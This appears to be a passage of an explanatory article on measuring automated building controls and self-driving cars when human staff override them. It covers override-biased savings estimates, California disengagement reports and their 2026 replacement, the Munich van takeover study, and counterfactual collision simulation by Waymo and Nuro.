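People also helped the program without taking control from it. The engineers regularly compared its decisions with those of the rules. Several times they found that an unnecessary constraint had prevented a sensible action, and they worked with Trane to relax the constraint. They also fixed software faults during the trial, which they give as one possible reason the savings grew over time. The 9% and 13% savings therefore include the effect of an expert team's work, and an owner who bought the software without the team might save less.

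### A 60-day example

Suppose a trial runs each controller for 30 days, 24 mild and 6 hot. Under the old rules, the building uses 100 units of energy on a mild day and 150 on a hot one. Under the new controller, it uses 90 on a mild day. On every hot day the staff override the new controller and return to the old rules, so the building uses 150 again.

The building uses 3,300 units in total under the rules and 3,060 in the new controller's 30 days. The apparent saving depends on how the analyst classifies the six overridden days.

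| Treatment of the six overridden days | Average daily use, old rules | Average daily use, new controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the new controller's record (as assigned) | 110 | 102 | 7.3% |
| Drop them from the new controller's record only (as run) | 110 | 90 | 18.2% |
| Move them to the old rules' record | 116.7 | 90 | 22.9% |
| Compare mild days only | 100 | 90 | 10.0% |

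The owner's bill would fall by 7.3%, the saving in joint performance, if the staff kept overriding the new controller whenever it was hot.

Dropping the overridden days raises the saving to 18.2% because only the new controller loses its hot days. Moving those days to the rules' record is worse still, because 12 of the rules' 36 days are then hot. An analyst could easily do this by accident by sorting the data by which program was running.

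Comparing only the mild days gives the correct saving for mild weather, 10%. Positivity fails in hot weather because the new controller never ran then without an override. Sorting the hours by temperature, as Luo and colleagues did, would also give 10%, because the analyst would have to leave out the hot group.

To estimate how the automation would perform alone over the whole month, the analyst needs to know how much energy it would have used on a hot day. If that amount is h, the saving is

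(1,140 − 6h) / 3,300.

The saving is 10% if the new controller would have used 135 units on a hot day, 4.5% if 165, and zero if 190. Luo and colleagues found that savings shrank in hot weather, which is a reason not to assume 135. Comfort matters as well as energy use. The controller might have used very little energy on hot days by leaving the offices uncomfortably warm, and the staff may have taken over for that reason.

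### Test protocols in 104 papers

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers that report 206 tests in real buildings. The tests covered reinforcement learning, which Luo and colleagues used, and model predictive control, in which software uses a model of the building and a forecast to plan some hours ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again with new measurements. The reviewers judged that 71% of the demonstrations used protocols that may make their savings estimates unreliable.

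In about a quarter of the tests, researchers compared the real building under the new controller with a simulation of the same building under the old one. These tests tended to report higher savings than tests with a measured baseline, although there were too few for a reliable statistical test. The reviewers point out that a building model's error is often as large as the 10–20% saving researchers are trying to detect, and that researchers adjust the model by hand and may unconsciously favour the new controller. Overrides can also distort the comparison, because real staff can step in to help the new controller, but nobody overrides the old one in the simulation unless the researchers model the operators. Without modelled operators, the test compares the joint performance of the new controller and staff with the automation-alone performance of the old controller.

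Tests shorter than a week also reported larger savings. In homes, the average cost saving was 57% in tests of less than seven days and 22% in longer ones, with longer tests weighted more heavily within each group. The reviewers suspect that stored heat is responsible. In winter, a new controller can start with a warm building and let it cool during the test, so the cost of reheating the walls and floors comes after the old controller has resumed. A short test may also end before the weather changes or the staff have any reason to intervene.

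The review recommends measuring the baseline in a real building, controlling all or most of the building, and testing for at least a week and preferably a month. In tests of commercial buildings that roughly met these standards, the weighted average energy saving was 15%. The review's discussion of protocols doesn't cover staff overrides, so a trial could follow all this advice and still drop overridden days from one controller's record. In the 60-day example, that mistake adds 11 percentage points to the calculated saving.

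### Controlling part of a building

In commercial buildings, tests that controlled only some rooms reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for whole-building tests. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, calculate how much these partial tests can overstate savings.

In a hypothetical heated building with two zones, the new controller runs only Zone 1. For each degree of temperature difference, 45 watts of heat pass from Zone 1 to the outdoors and 90 watts pass between the zones. If the controller lowers the temperature of Zone 1 by one degree, that zone needs 135 watts less heating. But 90 of those watts now come from Zone 2, where the ordinary controls have to replace them. The building saves only 45 watts, so a meter in Zone 1 shows three times the true saving.

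When energy prices change slowly, the overestimate as a fraction of the true saving is

heat conductance between the zones / heat conductance from the controlled zone to the outdoors,

or 90/45, which is 200%. For a room with no outside walls, the denominator is zero and the whole apparent saving is fictitious. The room uses less energy because its neighbours heat it.

Khabbazi and Kircher also simulated the two zones during five very cold days in Indiana, with electricity prices that varied by time of day. The cost of heating Zone 1 fell from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of $1.83, or 18%. Heating Zone 2 cost $1.21 more, so the building saved only $0.62, or about 1.5% of its total cost. The calculation assumes that heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference and that the other zones stay at their usual temperatures. Khabbazi and Kircher have yet to test their correction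 in a real building.

An as-run analysis can similarly miss extra energy use by leaving out hours instead of rooms. Suppose a controller saves 10 units of energy in the morning by letting the offices warm up, and an operator then takes over and uses 15 extra units to cool them. Counting only the hours under automatic control gives a saving of 10 units, even though the building used 5 more overall.

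### Five years in a Berkeley office building

*Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually long project in an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Between 2020 and 2025, model predictive control ran the heating and cooling of two floors for a total of 104 days. The first tests alternated weekly between it and the existing controls, and it used about 40% less energy. In tests during 2023 and 2024, it used 45% less.

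Those percentages have different baselines. After the first tests, the building's staff used what they had learned to improve the existing controls, adding schedules that followed occupancy. The later comparison used these improved controls as its baseline, so the new controller's measured saving excludes the gains that came from testing it. Baseline quality matters in other buildings too. *Field evaluation of performance of HVAC optimization system in commercial buildings*, an earlier study of an optimiser in four buildings, found savings of only 0–9% and noted that the technology may add little where the existing controls already follow best practice.

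During the 2023–24 tests, a wildfire broke out in the area and the operators closed the outside-air dampers completely. The controller malfunctioned because it kept planning as if outside air were available. The operators had a good reason to intervene, but because they overrode only the dampers, a log of the controller's mode could have shown normal automatic operation. Counting those hours against the controller would include the effect of the closed dampers, while excluding them would hide that the controller couldn't handle a foreseeable emergency.

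The developers then added a wildfire mode that sets the minimum and maximum outside air supply to zero. The controller can now plan around closed dampers, so its earlier record is a poor guide to how the new version would behave in the next fire.

Equipment failures led to another kind of intervention. Before the spring tests of 2025, the researchers found that one rooftop cooling unit had no working compressors and another had only half its capacity, so they changed the controller's limits to match. On a warm day before the change, the controller had kept calling for cooling that the broken unit couldn't supply. With the new limits, it brought in cold outside air through the following night and reduced discomfort the next day, though it overcooled some rooms. People had diagnosed the failure and entered the new limits, but Zanetti and colleagues describe the result as evidence of the controller's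 automated robustness. A count of overrides would not include this help, because nobody took control away from the software.

The researchers planned to run the new controller for two weeks at a time in 2023–24, unless operational problems prevented it. Three of the four runs ended early, after 6, 10 and 11 days. The paper doesn't give the reason for each or count the staff's interventions, so readers can't tell whether the missing days would have been harder for the controller than the ones it completed.

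The researchers spent less time on live monitoring in the later tests, as they became more confident in the system and improved its handling of errors. During the last summer test, in July 2025, they left the controller unattended for most of the 11 days, and no occupants complained. This was probably the closest the project came to observing the automation alone. However, the weather was mild, and energy use was lower because nobody had retuned the balance between comfort and cost for the new electricity prices. The test gives little idea of how the controller would perform unattended in a heatwave or with smoke outside.

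## Disengagement records of self-driving test vehicles

The researchers in Berkeley did not publish how many times staff stepped in to help their controller. By contrast, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their disengagements to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year from 2014 until the state changed its rules in 2026, and the DMV published the reports.

### What companies had to report

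The old rule, Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars with no driver, it covered deactivations needed for the safety of the occupants or the public. Companies described the road, the conditions and the cause, and stated whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started the disengagement. They also reported each car's monthly autonomous mileage.

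When a driver took over without a detected failure, the event counted as a disengagement only if safety required the takeover. To decide that, the company had to judge what would have happened if the driver had left its own system in control. The Robot Report notes in its coverage of the 2023 figures that each company had to determine for itself what a disengagement is.

The California DMV has described its disengagement reporting rule in two ways. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition on Every Single Metric* quotes a Waymo report as saying that the department chose the definition so that companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement". When the DMV abolished the reports in 2026, it described them as covering any deactivation. The rule's wording fits the first description better.

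A company's choice of which takeovers to report can greatly change its average miles per disengagement. Suppose two companies with identical software each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's drivers take over 100 times. One company reports every takeover and averages 1,000 miles per disengagement. The other reviews its recordings, reports only the five takeovers it judges were needed for safety, and averages 20,000.

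### Miles per disengagement in 2025

Claims Journal (2020) described the California figures as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, and reported that the companies themselves questioned their value. Journalists and companies still used them. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) mentions a Waymo blog post announcing a rise from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, ranked Waymo first with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520.34. The two decimal places overstate the precision of these figures, because each company defined the measure for itself.

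The last full set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog compiled these figures from those reports in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

| Company | Autonomous test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

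The arithmetic is right, but California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) can't confirm the entries because it gives only the combined distance for all companies. The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, about half of that distance. Other companies must have driven the rest, or the table leaves out some of these three companies' testing, such as testing without a driver. Driverless testing made up about 12% of the previous year's total (552,895 of 4,498,066 miles), according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2025).

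Consumer Watchdog used the figures to argue that Uber should not offer rides in cars running Nuro's software, which it called unproven. The DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

### Why the figures do not rank the software

Chance doesn't explain the gap between Zoox's and Waymo's reported disengagement rates. If disengagements occurred independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement for Zoox and from about 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo. But each company's rate depends on the software, the driver, the road and the reporting policy, and the reports don't separate their effects.

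A company that tests on quiet, wide streets will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in a crowded city centre. The number also depends on the aim of the test, because engineers who want to find faults send cars where they expect trouble, while those preparing a public launch may repeat the same routes for months. One company may tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and another to wait until the car has clearly made a mistake.

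The figures for a single company over time are also hard to interpret. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which could mean worse software, harder tests or more cautious drivers. Waymo's 19,234 miles in 2025 is more than a third below its figure in Crowe's ranking, but its software is unlikely to have become worse, since by then the company was carrying paying passengers in cars with no driver.

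A likelier reason is that the reports cover only testing. Once a company has a deployment permit, which allows it to offer a public service, it doesn't have to report that service's disengagements. Suppose a company drives a million miles on familiar streets with one disengagement per 50,000 miles, and 100,000 miles on motorways that are new to it with one per 2,000. It reports 70 disengagements, an average of one per 15,700 miles or so. The next year it opens a public service on the familiar streets and continues testing only on the motorways. Its reported average drops to one per 2,000 miles with no change in the software, because the reports no longer include the familiar streets.

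### The Munich field test

*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) gives far more detail about each takeover than California required. The researchers tested a Volkswagen van in Munich, running an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving program. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 trips on a suburban route of up to 9.9 kilometres with city streets, a rural road, a stretch of highway, 13 traffic lights and two roundabouts. A safety driver sat at the wheel, another person monitored the software, and a remote operator could guide or disengage the van. The researchers excluded two further trips because they knew the van's laser-based object detection wasn't working.

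The van drove 236 km autonomously in 378 minutes, with 30 disengagements, or one every 7.9 km. Six trips had none. The researchers counted only unplanned human takeovers, including those that got a stuck van moving again. An expert annotator used the recordings to sort each takeover into one of five classes.

| Class | The annotator's judgement |
|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | Without the takeover, an accident was highly probable |
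| Precautionary | The van misbehaved for a short time but would probably have recovered |
| Regulatory violation | The van would have broken a traffic rule, with no immediate danger |
| Operational deadlock | The van had stopped safely but could not plan a way to continue |
| False positive | The van was driving safely and legally, and the takeover was unnecessary |

The annotator also assigned a cause to each of the 30 disengagements. Perception, the software that detects and tracks what is around the van, accounted for 12 of them (40%). In eight of these, the software lost an object that it had already been tracking. In one case the object was a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate toward it. In three of the other four, the software classified a red traffic light as green or off, and in the fourth it failed to detect a green light.

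The planning software accounted for eight disengagements (26.7%). In six of them, the van got stuck behind vehicles parked in its lane because it couldn't tell a parked car from one waiting in a queue. The other two were hazardous encounters with vehicles hidden behind other traffic. In one, the van was turning left when an oncoming car with right of way appeared from behind a bus, too late for the van to respond.

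Hardware caused three takeovers (10%). The connection between the software and the van failed twice during steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road both times. One takeover (3.3%) followed an error of about two metres in the van's estimate of its position on the highway. The annotator attributed the remaining six (20%) to an over-cautious safety driver.

The van was recorded as passing 312 of 316 traffic lights without a disengagement, a success rate of 98.7%. At that rate, about 15% of trips past 13 lights would include at least one traffic-light failure. The 312 appear to include a light where the safety driver took over at the stop line, counted as a success because the annotator judged that the van was behaving correctly.

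Six of the 30 events were false positives. Judging from their descriptions, eight others were deadlocks and three were traffic violations, which leaves 13 that were either critical or precautionary. A company reporting this test could get quite different scores depending on which classes it counted.

| Takeovers counted | Number | Distance per takeover |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 7.9 km |
| All except false positives | 24 | 9.8 km |
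| Also excluding deadlocks | 16 | 14.8 km |
| Critical and precautionary only | 13 | 18.2 km |

### Judging takeovers after the event

The classes separate problems that a raw count combines, such as a deadlock behind a delivery van and a failed steering connection. But the line between a critical takeover and a precautionary one depends on whether the test vehicle would have recovered by itself. Although the annotator could make an informed guess from the software's internal records, nobody could observe what the vehicle would have done without the takeover.

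Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and suggest adding objective measures such as time to collision, along with driver interviews or notes recorded at the moment of takeover. The annotator used only recorded data, so a driver who had noticed a pedestrian's hesitation could not mention it. The researchers report no second opinion on the events, so readers can't tell how often another expert would have disagreed. The sample is also small, so even if the annotator was right every time, the 95% confidence interval for the share of over-cautious takeovers runs from about 8% to 39%.

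An unnecessary takeover can still be sensible. Five of the six false positives occurred as the van approached an object it had correctly detected. In eight other takeovers the van had lost track of the object, and the safety driver could not tell at the time which situation it was. Waiting for proof each time might have avoided the five unnecessary takeovers, but it might also have led to a collision with a bus.

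Seegert and colleagues interpret the six cases as a lack of trust, and recommend that the vehicle show the driver how confident it is. That would help only if the software's confidence falls when it is about to lose an object. If the display still showed high confidence as the software lost track of the bus, it would discourage the driver from taking over when a takeover was needed.

The review also started from the disengagements, so it could not find situations where the driver should have taken over but didn't. Annotators could look for some of these by reviewing a random sample of the remaining driving, mixed with the disengagement clips, without knowing in advance which clips contain a takeover. This would also reduce hindsight bias, since a reviewer who knows that the driver took over will tend to look for a reason.

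### Why a falling rate may not mean safer driving

Serious crashes are too rare for their rate to be measured quickly, so it is tempting to use the trend in disengagements instead. Under what Zhao and colleagues call classical confidence, it takes about 30 million miles without a crash to show that the crash rate is below one in 10 million miles. At any higher rate, the chance of driving that far without a crash would be at most 5%. Waymo's test miles for 2025 total about a ninth of that distance.

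Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on an extrapolated disengagement trend. Their objections, that the count includes needless takeovers and omits missed dangers, and that drivers may become less watchful as the software improves, become more serious when combined. If d is the number of dangerous situations the software creates in a given distance, c the share of them that the driver catches, and u the number of needless takeovers, then

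disengagements = c × d + u, and uncaught dangers = (1 − c) × d.

Suppose that in the first year, per 100,000 miles, the software creates 10 dangerous situations. The drivers catch 99% of them and also take over needlessly 40 times, which makes 49.9 disengagements and 0.1 uncaught dangers. The next year, an update halves the dangerous situations to 5. The drivers relax, make only 5 needless takeovers and catch 96% of the dangers. Disengagements fall to 9.8, but uncaught dangers rise to 0.2.

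The published score, miles per disengagement, has improved fivefold, from about 2,000 to 10,200, but the software alone has become only twice as safe. The car with its driver has become half as safe, and the score does not reflect that decline.

Engineers update self-driving software while they test it, so a disengagement trend over several years covers a series of different programs. Statisticians who use software reliability growth models to predict future failures from past ones assume that a program fails less often as engineers find and fix its faults. But a retrained neural network may lose abilities that the old one had. Zhao and colleagues point out that a change in the main software can also alter which failures the car's separate safety systems have to catch, so a safety system that worked well with the old version may work less well with the new one. Moving the cars to another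 city or country can also change the failure rate.

Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rate after a major update or in a new environment as different and unknown. Evidence from before the change still counts, but only as far as the assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new rates are related. Anyone who fits a smooth curve through the disengagement figures assumes such a relationship without stating it.

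### Finding faults and planning tests

Disengagements are still useful to engineers. Zhao and colleagues consider growth models valuable for predicting disengagements when planning tests, and reject them only as a basis for safety claims. A manager who expects 12 disengagements next month can schedule enough engineers to review them, and can investigate if there are 40.

Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a model suited to this purpose and applied it to the California reports of four manufacturers. It treats disengagements as recurrent events, meaning that the same car can have many, and adjusts for how far each car drives. In simplified form, if λ(t) is the rate of disengagements per 1,000 miles at time t and m(t) is the distance driven per day in thousands of miles, the expected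 number between days a and b is

∫ λ(t) × m(t) dt, from t = a to t = b.

Adjusting disengagement counts for miles driven matters because test programmes grow. If a fleet has 10 disengagements over 10,000 miles in January and 10 over 40,000 miles in June, the monthly count is the same but the rate has fallen from 1 to 0.25 per 1,000 miles. A test manager planning 50,000 miles in July would expect 12 or 13 disengagements at the June rate. Min and colleagues fitted standard growth curves and a more flexible curve that doesn't assume a particular shape, and measured the uncertainty of the results.

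The model estimates λ(t), the rate at which a company's cars and drivers produce reported disengagements. The researchers use this rate to measure the software's reliability, which is reasonable if driver behaviour, test routes and reporting rules stay fairly stable. λ(t) could fall because the software improved or because drivers were told to wait longer before taking over, and the fall alone isn't enough to distinguish between these causes.

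Descriptions of each disengagement are more useful for finding faults than the disengagement rate. The Munich team learned from 30 takeovers that its van loses tracked objects, can't recognise parked cars and needs to anticipate vehicles hidden from view. Engineers can work on these problems without knowing how many of the takeovers were necessary.

### Safety drivers who override people

Records of takeovers from a human driver can show something about supervisors that software tests can't. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) examines safety drivers who override remote drivers at Vay, a German company whose staff drive cars over a network link. A trainee drove the car remotely while a safety driver sat inside and could take over at any time. The study covers 25 remote drivers and more than 14,000 km. Interventions became much less frequent over a remote driver's first 400 km. The researchers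 also sorted 183 interventions by cause.

No self-driving software was in control, so its faults could not have caused these interventions. The causes were the remote driver, the network link and video, the traffic, or the safety driver's own caution. Because safety drivers regularly take over from competent remote drivers, evaluators have reason to expect some needless takeovers from competent software too.

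The trainees probably drove better with practice, but the learning curve may also reflect the safety drivers' growing trust in them. A safety driver who knows that a trainee is on a first trip is likely to keep a hand close to the wheel. The same ambiguity arises when takeovers decline after the first few weeks of a software test.

A company with both self-driving software and experienced remote drivers could assign them to the same route in random order, without telling the safety driver which was in control. The safety driver could still intervene at any time. Any difference in takeovers would reflect how the car drove rather than the safety driver's opinion of computers, provided the driving style didn't reveal which was in control.

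### California's 2026 rules

The rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 replace disengagement reports with several narrower records. The DMV said the old reports had given no meaningful insight into safety. Companies and others who commented on the draft had asked for a measure that excluded routine takeovers.

The nearest successor to the disengagement report is a monthly report of what the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* calls a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from driving reliably, including one that only degrades its performance. A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to such a failure, with the time, place and cause. It can no longer leave out a failure because a simulation predicts that the car would have driven safely without the takeover. The DMV can also request sensor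 data from up to 30 seconds before the event, which gives it some means of checking the company's account.

Other reports cover different parts of the problem:

- **Hard braking.** Companies report when the automation brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. They state what object the system perceived, if any.
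- **Immobilisations.** When a driverless test car stops and needs a person to move it, the company reports how long it stood there, what the automation and remote staff tried first, and who moved it.
- **Distance.** Companies report test miles with and without a driver separately.
- **Crashes and traffic violations.** Companies send the state their federal crash reports. Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a car in autonomous mode appears to break a traffic law.

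Some reporting now covers public services and privately owned cars. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires quarterly reports of takeovers after system failures in Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions but need a person ready to take over. The reports could eventually show how ordinary owners respond to failures, although those on private cars may omit the time and place. The DMV set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports.

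The new definition removes many needless takeovers from the count, but companies must still judge the cause of each takeover. When the Munich van turned left towards a car hidden behind a bus, its perception software's output was correct given what the sensors could detect, but its planning software had no way to anticipate a hidden vehicle. A company might reasonably decide that nothing had malfunctioned, and so leave one of the most dangerous moments of the test out of its count.

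Companies also no longer have to report the total number of safety-related takeovers. Analysts need the share of situations in which drivers intervened to calculate even the wide worst-case range for how the automation would perform alone. The old reports never properly supported this calculation, because they counted takeovers inconsistently and didn't count the situations left to the automation, but they came closer.

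The braking reports depend less on anyone's opinion because the car's sensors measure the deceleration, but overrides can still distort them. The rule covers braking by the automated system, so if a nervous driver brakes first, the event doesn't count. Two fleets with the same software could report different numbers of hard-braking events because of their drivers. Hard braking can also be the right response, such as when a child runs into the road.

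According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a light vehicle must now also complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before driverless testing, and a heavy one 500,000. If a car completed 50,000 miles without a crash, the classical calculation would support a crash rate below about one in 17,000 miles, and only for the car and its driver together. Most of the support for a claim of safety therefore has to come from the safety case, a structured argument backed by other evidence, which the rules also require.

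### What happens when takeovers count against a company

A safety driver who is unsure whether the car has seen a cyclist should take over. If each takeover lowers a published score, the company has a reason to prefer drivers who wait. Suppose a fleet has 100 takeovers a month, of which 5 prevent a crash and 95 are needless. Managers ask drivers to take over less readily, and the drivers stop making 60 of the needless takeovers and one of the necessary ones. Takeovers fall to 39 a month and miles per disengagement rise by a factor of about 2.6, but the fleet has one more crash a month.

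Even without an explicit order from managers, drivers may learn to hesitate before taking over if they have to explain every takeover to a supervisor or see colleagues ranked by how rarely they intervene. Seegert and colleagues recommend reducing unnecessary takeovers, partly because that would lower the total. This is a sensible aim in a research project whose staff examine each event, but it would be risky as a sales target.

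A company can also raise its score without changing how drivers behave. It can add easy miles on familiar roads, classify more takeovers as routine, or test difficult features in another state or on private land, where California's reports don't apply. Readers can't tell from the published totals whether a company did any of this or wrote better software.

California's new rules should ease the pressure on drivers, since a company no longer has to report a takeover made purely out of caution. The pressure now falls on the people who classify takeovers. If a driver brakes for a cyclist and the recording shows that the software reacted slowly, someone at the company has to decide whether that was a malfunction. Companies could protect drivers' judgement by not tying their pay or ratings to the number of takeovers, and outside reviewers could reclassify a random sample to check whether the company's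 decisions are consistent.

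## Simulating what would have happened without the override

A reviewer who wants to know whether the software would have avoided the cyclist can use counterfactual simulation, which means replaying the recording in a simulator without the driver's intervention. In the earlier fleet example, counterfactual simulation would estimate q, the automation's harm rate in overridden situations. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts what the car and everyone near it would have done.

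### Replaying a takeover

Schwall and colleagues describe the procedure that Waymo used in its 2020 study of driving around Phoenix, Arizona:

1. Restore the moment of the takeover. Analysts give the simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the safety driver intervened, along with the recorded sensor data.
2. Run the software forward for a few seconds. Analysts use the version that was driving the car that day, and the simulator calculates the path the car would have taken.
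3. Compare this path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the car would never have been in the same place as anyone else at the same time, the replay ends without a contact.
4. If two paths overlap, replace the other road user's recorded path with a modelled reaction. The model sets a delay before the person responds and limits how hard they can brake or swerve.
5. If the paths still overlap, grade the contact by what the car hits, how fast and at what angle.

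Analysts need the fourth step because a takeover can change what other people do. Suppose the software slows the test car for a pedestrian near a crossing while another car follows. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the test car, and the following car, still on its recorded path, drives into it. A real driver would probably have slowed too, so the analysts let the modelled driver brake before they decide whether the cars would have made contact.

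Everything before the takeover really happened, so these replays are more realistic than scenes that engineers invent. But a replay of a few seconds doesn't show how the rest of the trip would have gone. If a car had stopped behind a parked van and couldn't plan a way round it, the replay would show no collision, though without the takeover the car might have blocked the road for an hour.

### Waymo's 2020 study

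The study covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. There were 20 real contacts, and the replays predicted 27 more if the safety drivers had not taken over. Two of the real contacts followed takeovers, and the replays predicted worse collisions without the takeovers. The researchers counted those two as simulated, for a total of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

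The 18 actual contacts over 6.1 million miles give a rate of about 3.0 per million miles. Adding the 29 simulated contacts raises it to 7.7. The rate for the car and driver together is strictly 3.3, because it counts all 20 real contacts. If the simulations are right, the safety drivers prevented more than half of the contacts that the software would have had alone.

The total of 47 includes all 20 real contacts. If any of those resulted from a harmful takeover, like the one Waymo described in Mountain View, the total slightly overstates how many contacts the automation would have had on its own.

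The simulated contacts were also of different types from the actual ones.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning paths) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist striking the car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

A safety driver waiting at a red light can do little about a car approaching from behind, but can brake or steer away when someone pulls out of a side road. An analyst who looked only at the actual contacts would have seen mainly other drivers hitting the car from behind, and would have missed most of the angled collisions. The simulated contacts were also more serious. Waymo put 13 of the 29 in a class with at least a 10% chance of injury, compared with 4 of the 18 actual contacts. It expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening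 injuries.

Schwall and colleagues emphasise that nearly all the contacts involved a mistake by another road user. In the most severe, which was simulated, an oncoming driver wrongly turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the software braked but slowed the car by only 12 mph before impact. It was one of 27 simulated contacts that safety drivers avoided on the road. Fault matters in assigning responsibility, but automation-alone performance includes every contact the software would fail to avoid, whoever caused it.

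Fewer than 0.1% of disengagements led to a simulated contact. Since 27 did, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. With so many, even a small error rate in the replays would substantially change the result. If the replays wrongly showed no contact for one disengagement in a thousand, they missed at least 27 contacts, and the rate would rise from 7.7 to about 12 per million miles.

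### Google's one in five

An older figure makes takeovers look far more important. The claim that roughly one in five manual disengagements would have ended in contact comes from Google's report to California for the 14 months to November 2015, before its car project became Waymo. The following year's report, by Waymo (2016), repeats the totals for that period. The cars drove 424,331 miles, and drivers made about 0.16 reportable takeovers per thousand miles. That is just under 70 takeovers, and one in five would be about 14 contacts.

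The company had selected those few takeovers, under California's definition, from many thousands of disengagements a year. It also used its simulator to help decide which takeovers mattered for safety, so the replays may have affected the denominator as well as the number of contacts. The 2020 study included every disengagement in its denominator. If Schwall and colleagues had first narrowed their list to the 135 most serious disengagements, their 27 contacts would also have given a rate of one in five.

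Distance is a fairer basis for comparison. One fifth of 0.16 per thousand miles is 32 simulated contacts per million miles, compared with 4.8 per million in the 2020 study. The software had probably improved a lot. But the earlier miles were in California and the later ones in Arizona, and the drivers and the simulator may have changed too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the software.

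### Fractional collisions

In the 2020 study, Waymo's models gave each road user a single reaction, although one driver may brake in time where another would not. Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Collisions*, describe how Nuro, another developer of self-driving software, deals with this. Their method starts with a conflict between two road users. It identifies the initiator, who did something surprising, and the responder, who had to react. It then finds the earliest moment at which the responder could have noticed the conflict, and replays what follows with a range of reaction times and braking strengths. A crash model grades each result, and the analyst weights it by how common that reaction is among human drivers:

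P(injury) = Σ P(r) × I(r),

where r is a possible reaction, P(r) is its probability, and I(r) is 1 if the replay with that reaction ends in injury and 0 if it doesn't. The same sum gives the probability of property damage.

In one of their examples, a cyclist crosses a stop line into the path of a car. The result is a 20% chance of injury, a 30% chance of property damage and a 50% chance of no collision. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver has ten equally likely reaction times. With the five fastest, the driver stops in time. With the next three, the car hits the cyclist at low speed, and with the two slowest, it injures the cyclist. The conflict then counts as 0.2 of an injury collision and 0.3 of a property-damage collision. "Property damage" is a lenient label here, because the method applies it to any contact with a cyclist at less than 5 mph.

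Ten conflicts like this would add up to two expected injury collisions and three expected property-damage collisions. A model with a single driver reaction would instead produce no collisions in ten replays if that reaction was slightly quicker than the middle of the range, or ten if it was slightly slower.

### Nuro's check against real collisions

Roy-Singh and colleagues tested the method on reconstructions of 316 real scenes. Of these, 82 came from SHRP2, an American project that put recording instruments in volunteers' cars, and the rest came from dashboard-camera videos supplied by the company Nexar. They applied their reaction models to the responder in each scene and compared the expected number of collisions with the actual number. Many of the Nexar reconstructions were poor, and the final totals include 168 of the 234.

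| Severity | SHRP2, actual | SHRP2, predicted | Nexar, actual | Nexar, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 0 | 2.1 | 11 | 8.8 |
| Other injury | 10 | 11.9 | 61 | 33.9 |
| Property damage | 7 | 3.2 | 59 | 36.1 |
| All collisions | 17 | 17.2 | 131 | 78.7 |

The predictions came within 1% of the real number of collisions, as the paper's abstract reports, only for the SHRP2 total. That total was close because the method predicted 40% too many injury collisions and fewer than half of the property-damage ones, and these errors happened to cancel. For the Nexar scenes, it predicted 40% too few collisions. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute part of that shortfall to the choice of videos, most of which showed collisions. Drivers who crashed probably reacted worse than average, so a model of the whole population should predict fewer crashes than they had.

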